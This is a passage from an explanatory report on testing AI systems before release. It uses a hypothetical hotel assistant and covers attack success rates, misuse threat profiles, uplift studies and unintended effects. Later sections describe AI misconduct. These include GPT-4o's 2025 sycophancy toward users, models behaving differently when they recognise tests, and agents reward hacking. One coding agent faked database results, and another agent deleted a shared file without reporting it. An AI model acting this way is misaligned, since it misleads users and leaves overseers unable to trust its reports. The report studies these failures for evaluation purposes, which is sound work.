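If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once is about 1% in ten attempts, 10% in 100, and 63% in 1,000. A program can send 1,000 messages in an afternoon, so a determined attacker would have better than even odds at the rate that 3,000 clean tests can just about rule out for an ordinary guest.

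To keep the chance of a breach below 5% over 1,000 attempts, each attempt's chance of success has to be below about one in 20,000, and supporting that figure would take roughly 58,000 clean tests. Limiting the number of attempts takes much less work. If the assistant locks a booking after five failed requests, an attacker with a 0.1% chance per attempt has a 0.5% chance overall, as long as he can't get around the lock by opening new accounts.

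Real attempts are seldom independent. Some messages will never work however often the attacker repeats them, which makes the formula too pessimistic. More often it is too optimistic, since a person learns from each refusal and improves the next message. (A later section covers how testers imitate such people.)

Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 messages, basing each on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. One trial can still be strong evidence. In Kaur's illustration, an expert's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against an unsafe one. A failed campaign is then as much evidence that the system is acceptable as about 4,400 clean prompts are that the failure rate is 0.05% and not 0.1%. But testers can't know that the campaign is this good unless they have tried it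 on a system with a known fault, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the result of such a check.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

A count of passes and failures discards information about near misses. Two messages may both get a refusal, although one would get an answer once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that difference to predict failures that have not yet happened. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

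The method first estimates, for each test message, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. It can do this by sampling many responses, or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the words of one particular bad answer. It then uses the ten highest probabilities to estimate how the highest probability grows with the number of messages. If p is the highest probability among n messages, the method assumes that −log p falls by the same factor each time n is multiplied by ten.

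Suppose the worst of 100 messages to the hotel assistant has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a disclosure, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in messages, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻²·²⁵, or about one in 180, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 50. A team that has never seen a disclosure can therefore still expect to receive a message with about a one in 50 chance of producing one.

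Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote up to 100,000 requests for each substance, so the researchers could check their forecasts against the larger set. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is.

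If the forecast is 50 disclosures a month, an error of a factor of ten means the true number could be five or 500. Even a forecast that rough may be enough to decide whether to release the assistant or fix it first. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and searched them for a key word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

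The researchers extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, but a model that receives billions of queries a day would need far more. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies. The method therefore accounts for the larger number of queries in real use, but not for how those queries differ from the ones used in testing.

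### Leaked, outdated and recognised tests

A test can also stop resembling real use because the model has already seen it, as its training text may include published tests and their answers. Pandey (2026), in *Your ML model passed every test*, lists less obvious ways this can happen, such as near-duplicates of test items in the training data and training data from a later date than the test. If the provider trained the hotel assistant on 1,000 of the 3,000 test conversations, only the other 2,000 are evidence about new guests, and the limit rises from 50 disclosures a month to 75.

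The provider can search its training data for the test items. The hotel group usually can't, but it can write its own tests and keep them private, or reword the existing ones, as in metamorphic testing, and see whether the results get worse. Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain test sets that developers never see.

Public tests may differ from real use even if no item has leaked. Kaur compared the wording of two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts within the sets had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other, but less than 0.06 to the real messages. Some difference is intended, since most people don't ask a chatbot for help with a crime. These sets don't represent ordinary users, and it is unknown whether they represent real attackers, because Kaur knew of no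 large public collection of real attacks.

Real use also changes over time. An airline strike could bring the hotel thousands of stranded guests in a day, all asking for exceptions that were rare when the team wrote its tests. This is one reason to keep monitoring the system after release.

The most awkward case is a system that behaves differently during a test. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a simple example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a small database about six times faster. The database passed its tests but had stopped storing data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the new code calculated each expected answer instead of looking it up, which would have failed at once with real customers' data.

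A language model may pick up on similar clues. The simulated guests might all be called Test User, make no spelling mistakes and have bookings for past dates. If the model is more careful when a conversation looks like a test, a clean record describes only its careful behaviour. Suppose it recognises 90% of the 3,000 conversations as tests. At best, the remaining 300 are evidence about real guests, and the limit rises to 500 disclosures a month. More tests of the same kind may not help, since the model can respond to them all in the same way. Making tests harder to tell from real use is better, for instance by basing them on past chats with the personal details removed.

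### Surveys of failures after testing

The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 140 people in August 2026, mostly about AI agents at work. Of those whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that, within the past year, at least one AI feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that affected customers (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

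VentureBeat's October survey gave a much lower figure. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, reports that 42% of those who test before release had seen failures get past the tests, and that about half of these reached customers. That is roughly 21%, compared with 61% in August. The August respondents were self-selected readers and panel members, and such a large drop in two months probably has more to do with who answered, or how VentureBeat worded the question, than with better testing.

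Neither figure is a failure rate, because a company that had trouble with one of the 200 AI features it released would answer yes, and so would a company whose only feature failed every day. The surveys also leave out the faults that testing caught, so they can't show how much worse the results would have been without testing.

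## Questions about malicious use

Even a carefully measured failure rate doesn't show why someone might want the hotel group's assistant to fail. Safeguards that stop a thief from collecting thousands of guests' phone numbers may do nothing against the man looking for his former partner, who needs only one disclosure. A reviewer therefore has to describe who might misuse a system and what they would be trying to do.

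### Abuse cases

Software engineers already write use cases, which are short accounts of how someone gets something done with a system, such as checking a balance at a cash machine. McDermott and Fox's *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (1999) adapted this format into the abuse case, in which the interaction must do actual harm to the system, a user or another stakeholder. An intruder who sees the key to an encrypted conversation completes an abuse case only if he then does harm with it, for example by posting it on a public website.

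Abuse cases describe the attacker's resources, skills and objectives in more detail than use cases describe the user, because the right defence depends on them. McDermott and Fox illustrate this with an online laboratory where students practise computer security. One imagined intruder, the "Script Kiddie", works alone with other people's tools and spends about 24 hours on an attack. Another, the "Nazgul", is funded by an organisation, can design his own operating system and may spend 90 days. A short encryption key might stop the Script Kiddie but not the Nazgul. To test the defences, McDermott and Fox suggest forming a team with the same skills and resources as the attacker and having it attack the system.

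Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, use the term "misuse case" for a function that the system should not allow. Their template has fields for the attacker's profile, the worst outcome, who would be harmed, and the points where the system could prevent or detect the misuse. They advise engineers to list the ordinary uses first and then look for misuse among them, since many attacks rely largely on a system's normal functions. For instance, someone can flood an online shop by repeatedly registering as a new customer. Similarly, a guest who falsely reports a broken shower to get a refund is using the hotel assistant's normal refund function.

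### Harmful use without a break-in

This method works when engineers can list what a system does. The hotel's payment tool has one function, so a team could think through its misuses in an afternoon. Khlaaf pointed out that a general-purpose language model has too many possible uses to list.

Attackers in the older abuse cases also exceed their rights at some point, for example by taking over an administrator's account, and engineers can guard that point. Misuse of a general-purpose model may involve no such step. An accountant or a fraudster could ask a chatbot, in the same words, for a polite email asking a customer to confirm new bank details. The model works correctly in both cases, and any harm happens later, where the developer can't see it.

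The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes between unauthorized access, where someone breaks into a system, and unauthorized use, where someone with legitimate access uses it for a forbidden purpose. Conventional security testing mostly deals with break-ins. To judge unauthorized use, a reviewer has to consider everything else the person would need to do to achieve that purpose, most of which doesn't involve the model.

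### The draft guidelines in NIST AI 800-1

The institute was part of NIST, the US standards agency, which numbered the document NIST AI 800-1. It contains voluntary guidelines for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The guidelines have seven objectives:

| Objective | What the developer should do |
| --- | --- |
| Identify potential misuse | Predict the model's abilities from similar models already in use, and describe who might misuse them |
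| Plan to manage it | Decide which safeguards each dangerous ability requires, and what to do if they fall short |
| Protect the model from unauthorized access | Guard against theft, including by employees |
| Measure the risk | Test the relevant abilities, and have a red team try to get around the safeguards |
| Mitigate the risk before deployment | Add safeguards, estimate the residual risk, and change or delay the release if it is too high |
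| Monitor and respond | Look for misuse, act on it, and protect outsiders who report problems |
| Disclose | Publish methods, results and incidents as far as this is safe |

Under the first objective, the developer writes threat profiles. Each one identifies the attacker, the malicious task, how the attacker could use the model for it, and how this would lead to harm. Threat profiles closely resemble abuse cases, except that most of the events they describe may take place outside the system.

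The institute stresses that serious harm usually requires a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. Suppose a harmful project has four steps, and a beginner has independent chances of 50%, 10%, 20% and 50% of completing them. His chance of completing the whole project is 0.5%. A model that raises his chance at the first step from 50% to 90% increases this to 0.9%, while one that raises his chance at the second step from 10% to 50% increases it to 2.5%. Help matters most at the step where most people fail, and a developer can't identify that step by studying the model alone. If one step needs a material that nobody will sell him, the model's help with the others may make no difference.

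The guidelines apply to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which announced the second draft in January 2025, listed greater emphasis on marginal risk as one of the changes.

The institute lists seven difficulties in measuring the risk of misuse, starting with the number of possible uses and the chain of tasks that misuse can involve. Developers also can't reliably predict a model's abilities from its size or training data. Evaluators may lack an attacker's time, equipment or expertise, and imitating an attacker realistically could be dangerous or unethical. Good performance on an inexpensive test may not carry over to realistic conditions. Only a few people know enough to judge some of the risks, and they may have to keep that knowledge secret. Safeguards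 tend to be brittle, and methods for testing them are new.

NIST accepted comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a policy tracker, lists the status since that date as "processing consultation". The draft is still useful as a set of questions, but a company that follows it can't claim to comply with a finished standard.

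### Eight questions for a reviewer

The abuse-case papers and the NIST draft lead to eight questions, which apply to a hotel assistant as well as to a foundation model:

| Question | What counts as an answer |
| --- | --- |
| Who would misuse it, and with what skill, money and time? | A type of person with stated limits, not just "bad actors" |
| For what end? | A particular harm to particular people |
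| Which step of the harmful task does it make easier? | The whole chain of steps, with the system's part marked |
| What could this person do without it? | A comparison with named tools, preferably a measured one |
| How far does it let one person act at scale? | Attempts or victims per day, with and without the system |
| Which safeguards stand in the way, and how did someone test them? | Results from testers with at least the attacker's skill and time |
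| What happens if someone steals the model or its access keys? | A list of what each key opens and how quickly its owner can cancel it |
| How would anyone notice misuse and stop it? | A warning sign, a person who receives it, and that person's authority to act |

Developers often don't state the attacker's skill and resources, which makes their test results hard to interpret. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Evaluators would fix the profile before the test, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance. Otherwise, a company could find that its model helped a chemistry graduate and then decide that only help to complete beginners mattered.

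Reviewers need to ask about scale separately because a model can add a great deal of risk without doing anything better than a person. Suppose a fraudster writes 20 personal messages a day and one recipient in 1,000 pays. He finds a victim every 50 days. With a model that writes 20,000 equally convincing messages a day, he finds 20 victims a day. An experiment that compared only the quality of the messages would show no difference.

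Developers have several places to put safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a summary of an August 2026 report, lists filtering of training data, further training after that, monitoring and control over who gets access. It adds evaluation before release, which informs the other decisions. The institute advises developers to establish that safeguards work before relying on them, and to leave a margin of safety because attackers keep learning after the release. (How adversarial testers do this is the subject of a later section.)

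Theft can make many of these safeguards irrelevant. A model's weights are the numbers that training produced, and anyone who copies them can run the model on his own computers, where the developer can't monitor or block him. He can also retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The institute recommends limiting employees' access to the weights, and it advises against developing a model whose safety depends on secrecy until the developer has dealt adequately with the risk of theft. A stolen access key is less serious because its owner can cancel it if he notices the theft. Zhang makes a related point about open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, so no theft is necessary, and they can't undo the release.

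The institute suggests monitoring for misuse with cheap automated checks and having people examine what the checks find. When several companies are involved, it is often unclear who should do this. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May 2026 meeting with more than 400 participants ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", NIST's current term for AI). It lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as still needing clarification. A hotel group would do well to settle this in its contract with the provider.

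### Uplift studies

In an uplift study, researchers give a model to some people and not to others to measure uplift, the change in what people can do because they have access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends describing each trial more exactly, as measuring the effect of a particular system on a particular outcome, for a particular population, compared with a stated alternative. The word "uplift" assumes that the effect is positive, which the trial is supposed to test.

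Early studies were often too weak to support firm conclusions. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) found that existing studies, including evaluations by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had too few participants, lacked control groups or used methods that other researchers couldn't compare.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The assessors didn't know who had used a model.

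The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models managed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show much about whether models help. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the much lower rates observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate to a quarter to models multiplying it by 2.6.

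Other measures gave some sign of an effect. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On one of the core tasks, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with models thought the models less helpful at the end than they had in the second week.

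*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect on tasks that people do at a computer. In the study, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no science background and alternated between using models and using the internet alone. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and each worked in one condition. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had tried, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often scored better alone than when novices used them.

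In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potential for misuse, which suggests the safeguards didn't hinder them much. This figure reflects how easy people found the task and doesn't measure what they obtained, but it is a poor sign for anyone who relies on refusals.

The two studies are consistent if models help most with reading, planning and answering questions, while beginners still fail at handling materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also have trouble recognising a wrong answer or knowing what to ask next. The models in both studies date from 2025, so neither study measures what the models of late 2026 can do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

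In an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had a model from the start, another had only a search engine, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Comparing the first two groups shows how much a model helps someone create a plan, and the third group shows how much it helps someone improve one. The researchers defined the participants, the kinds of attack and the criteria for a meaningful improvement in advance.

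Graders considered some instructions in the model-assisted plans equal to an expert's. However, Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools in only one of the four areas, radiological weapons. A reviewer who looked only at the model's answers would have reached a more alarming conclusion. A written plan also leaves out the physical work that most participants in the laboratory trial could not complete.

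Such studies still have no settled method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comment on draft best practices in late November.

### Three ways to misuse the hotel assistant

Few people would use a hotel chatbot to plan a weapons attack. If a guest asks it to write a convincing fake invoice, the hotel group may want to block the request to save money and avoid embarrassment, but the marginal risk is close to zero because the guest can get the same invoice from any public chatbot. The serious risks come from the bookings and the payment tool that the hotel group has connected to the model.

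The model's developer can't assess those connections for every customer. Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) had asked the institute to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context, with chatbots as the example of the latter. For the hotel assistant, three threat profiles cover most of the ground:

| | Refund fraud | Collecting guests' data | Finding one guest |
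| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who | A guest with no special skill | A thief who can write a simple program | A former partner who knows her email address and birthday |
| What he wants | Up to $200 | Booking details that make a fake payment request believable | Her hotel and the dates of her stay |
| What he could do without the assistant | Tell the same story at the front desk | Buy leaked data, or send vague messages | Phone hotels and ask for her |
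| Scale | Hundreds of guests, once a trick spreads online | Thousands of bookings in a night | One success is enough |

A guest who complains about a broken shower at the front desk has to tell a receptionist, who may send someone to look at it. The assistant removes that obstacle to false complaints. The hotel group can measure the effect with a small uplift study, putting the assistant in a randomly chosen half of its hotels. If shower complaints rise from four to nine per 1,000 stays in those hotels and stay level in the others, while repair staff find no more broken showers than before, most of the extra complaints are probably invented.

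If the $200 limit applies to each refund and not to each booking, a guest can also collect $600 by complaining about the shower, the noise and the breakfast in three separate chats. A tester who checks only that the assistant refuses a refund of $200.01 would miss this. A limit per booking is easy to program, and it belongs in the payment system so that it still applies if someone steals the assistant's access key and bypasses the chat.

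The same problem with keys is worse for guests' data. If the assistant's key to the booking database can read every booking, a thief who steals it can do the same without talking to the model, so the 3,000 clean test conversations are irrelevant to this attack. If the provider uses one key for all its customers, the thief can also read the bookings of other hotel groups. A safer design gives each conversation a temporary key that opens only the logged-in guest's bookings. The hotel group could also add a few invented bookings to the database to detect a thief who gets in anyway. No real guest will ask about them, so any attempt to read one should raise an alarm.

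Login protects the guest from strangers, but her former partner may know her password or still share an email account with her. His personal knowledge matters more than his technical skill, and a test team of security specialists who have never met her would underestimate him. A code sent to her phone would help, as long as he can't read her messages. The assistant could also decline to give a hotel's name and address in chat, since a guest can find them in her confirmation email, although the former partner may be able to read that too. If the hotel group finds out that he has seen the booking, someone has to call her and offer her a room elsewhere, because cancelling a key won't help.

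### Small increases that add up

Assessing only the marginal risk of each model misses risk that accumulates over many releases. If each new model makes a certain crime 10% easier than the best model before it, each developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as small. After 20 releases, the crime is almost seven times (1.1²⁰) as easy as it was at the start, though nobody has approved an increase of that size.

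The problem comes from the choice of baseline. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to take account of tools that attackers already have, including existing models, so every release raises the baseline for the next. The control groups in the uplift studies worked without any AI, so those studies estimate the combined effect of all the progress in language models up to that point. Either figure can mislead if a developer reports it alone. The first can lead a developer to call a model safe because its predecessor was almost as dangerous, and the second can lead a developer to blame a model for abilities that people could already get elsewhere.

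The right baseline depends on the decision. For a decision about whether to withhold one model, the comparison with existing tools matters, since an attacker who can get equal help elsewhere loses nothing when this model refuses him. For decisions about what rules should apply to all developers, or how much a government should spend on defences, the total increase since a fixed date matters. A developer can report both and set a limit on the total increase. The fixed baseline will become harder to measure as AI spreads into search engines and fewer people remember how to work without it.

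Even comparing an assistant with existing tools takes judgment. Zhang, citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report, notes that a shared baseline is often difficult to establish. A professional thief can buy leaked data that may be out of reach for a teenager, so the same assistant can help the teenager a lot without adding anything to what the thief can already do. A company that wants a low estimate of the added risk will be tempted to assume a very capable attacker.

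### The cost of refusing honest users

Safeguards against misuse also affect people with good reasons to ask. Suppose guests make 2,000 complaints a month through the assistant and 100 of them are invented. The hotel group adds an automatic check that flags 80% of the invented complaints and 10% of the honest ones:

flagged complaints = 80 invented + 190 honest = 270

About 70% of the flagged guests are telling the truth. If the assistant refuses all 270, the hotel saves at most $16,000 and turns away 190 people who had a real problem with their room. If it sends them to staff, who spend ten minutes on each, the checks take 45 hours of staff time a month, and most honest guests still get their money. The institute recommends this tiered approach for monitoring, and it suits refunds because a short delay does little harm.

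The same arithmetic applies to a general-purpose model that refuses questions about viruses or computer security. Most of the people it turns away are probably students, nurses and engineers, because they far outnumber attackers. Giving verified professionals wider access reduces this problem, but the developer then has to collect information about their identities. The institute acknowledges that safeguards can reduce privacy and researchers' access, and advises developers to weigh the drawbacks against the benefits.

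The two possible errors differ far more in the harm they cause when the guest's former partner is looking for her. If the assistant wrongly refuses to name a hotel, an honest guest has to search her email or make a phone call, but if it tells the former partner, the guest he is looking for may be in physical danger. The hotel group can reasonably accept thousands of unnecessary refusals to prevent one such disclosure, though it would be absurd to accept that many to prevent one improper $90 refund.

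## Questions about unintended effects

An AI system can also do harm when everyone involved means well. Suppose a family asks the hotel assistant for a quieter room, and the assistant frees one by moving another guest to a room above the bar. The family didn't ask for the other guest to be moved, and the hotel group didn't want it. The threat profiles from the previous section would have missed this, because each starts with an attacker.

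Such effects can come about in at least five ways, and a test for one may miss the others:

| What happens | At the hotel |
| --- | --- |
| The system makes an error | The assistant tells a guest in a wheelchair that the pool has a lift, and it has none |
| It achieves what someone measured instead of what they wanted | It raises its guest ratings by granting refunds that the policy forbids |
| People rely on it too much | Staff approve the refunds it recommends without reading the complaint |
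| It interacts badly with another system | It refunds a guest whom the front desk has already refunded |
| It takes side actions during a task | It moves one guest to make room for another |

### Evidence from recorded incidents

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied how AI has caused harm in practice. Hoffmann works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, and drew on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, which depends largely on press reports. The study identifies six mechanisms. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional:

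- AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions and biased output.
- Failures of human oversight, in which the people who should catch a system's mistakes don't.
- Integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where someone has put it.

The wrong answer about the pool is an AI failure, and the careless approvals are a failure of oversight. The double refund is integration harm if both systems work as designed. The improper refunds and the side action are harder to classify. Hoffmann's first category is broad enough for both, but a reviewer should list them separately, since an assistant that games its ratings will pass any test based on ratings. Over-reliance is also broader than failed oversight, since a guest who books a room because of the pool lift is relying on the assistant without supervising it.

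Hoffmann tested the categories on a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures contributed to 89, more than any other mechanism. These counts don't show how common each mechanism is in the world, because journalists prefer striking stories. Hoffmann suspects that integration harm is underrepresented. Some effects, such as students learning less because they rely on AI, rarely appear as incidents.

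One oversight case concerns an English test for people who wanted to stay in Britain. The testing organisation, ETS, used voice recognition software to find candidates who had sent someone else to take the test. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. A rate that high should have made staff doubt the software, and two of them had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. ETS still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled visas and began deportations.

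Hoffmann thinks automation bias (treating a machine's output as more objective than it is) and anchoring bias (staying close to the first judgement one sees) probably influenced the staff. A second reviewer offers little protection if both start from the same flag. People may also follow a system they distrust. American doctors can overrule NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, but many rely heavily on its scores because they fear losing their licences if they seem to over-prescribe.

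One of Hoffmann's examples of integration harm is ShotSpotter, which the Chicago police adopted in 2016 to detect gunfire by sound. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, double the earlier number. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911 and were less likely to make an arrest. Both effects could occur even if every alarm were correct, so testing the detector's accuracy would not have predicted them.

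### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of a failed review. The review concerned an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users too much. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) recounts a reported exchange in which a user had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

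After general training on text, an OpenAI model learns from examples of good responses. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI usually tests many small changes to a model separately and then combines them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

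Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory feature, which lets it use details from a user's earlier conversations, also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

Before launch, the model went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered |
| --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality |
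| Expert testing | Long conversations with experienced staff, who judged how the model felt to use |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide |
| A/B tests | Reactions of a small number of real users |

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were concerned more with its tone and style than with sycophancy. None of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it.

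OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' unease alone was enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update, citing positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's written instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

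OpenAI afterwards changed its rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch even if the A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testing by hand, offer some users an early trial version, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

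Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that such a review produces hundreds of signals, and sees the launch as typical of engineers, who trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. It is unclear how much weight the gut feeling deserves. If testers feel uneasy about every other update and are usually wrong, blocking each one would hold back many sound updates. OpenAI's account describes one occasion when they were right. A company can find out more by recording its testers' doubts before each launch and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

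### Why the A/B test missed the problem

In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others the old one, and the company compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the product. But OpenAI had also trained the updated model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test measured whether the training had made users more pleased with the answers, which it probably had.

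A simple model shows the difficulty. Let H be how much an answer helps the user, F how much it flatters, and R the rating the user gives at once:

R = H + F

Suppose the old version scores 7 for help and 1 for flattery, so its rating is 8. The new version scores 6 for help and 3 for flattery, so its rating is 9. The A/B test shows a one-point improvement even though the answers have become less helpful. Testing on a million more users would make the estimate of the rating more precise, but it would not measure how helpful the answers are.

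Here R is a proxy goal, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developer wants. A proxy can be a good guide until someone optimises for it. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means the user received a bad answer. Before the update, a higher rating may well have meant a better model. Training weakens the link between ratings and quality because it rewards anything that raises the rating, including flattery.

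The A/B test was independent of the training data in one respect, because its users were new. It could have revealed that a model pleased only the people whose ratings OpenAI had trained on, but not an error of judgement that both groups share. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the response. This was the case in both the training data and the A/B test. Both also record reactions soon after the answer, while the harm from bad advice may appear weeks later.

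OpenAI has not published how it weighted its reward signals or the results of the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The argument for a second measure holds either way. A metamorphic test would suit sycophancy well. The tester asks the same factual question twice, adding a mistaken opinion the second time, and checks that the facts in the answer stay the same.

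If the provider trains the hotel assistant on guests' star ratings, the hotel group shouldn't base the release decision on those ratings alone. It can also compare the refunds with what the policy allows and count the guests who arrive with a promise the front desk can't keep.

### Agents that cheat on tasks

An agent can also exploit a poor measure while it works. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. If the hotel group tells its assistant to resolve every complaint within ten minutes, the assistant might mark unresolved complaints as resolved to meet the limit.

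The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further results from the same test:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
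| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion, but the run would have passed a check of free disk space.

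The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences between models may be due to chance. The gap of more than 50 points between the two Google models is far too large for chance to explain, and it shows that a buyer can infer little from the developer's name. The hotel group can't use the 0.8% figure to predict 400 incidents a month, because the 25 scenarios are not a sample of its guests' conversations. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

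Cheating is hard to measure because evaluators usually rely on people or language models to spot it, and Efroni warns that both can be unreliable. Efroni's solution is to plant loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to read agents' full records of reasoning and actions. The institute treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

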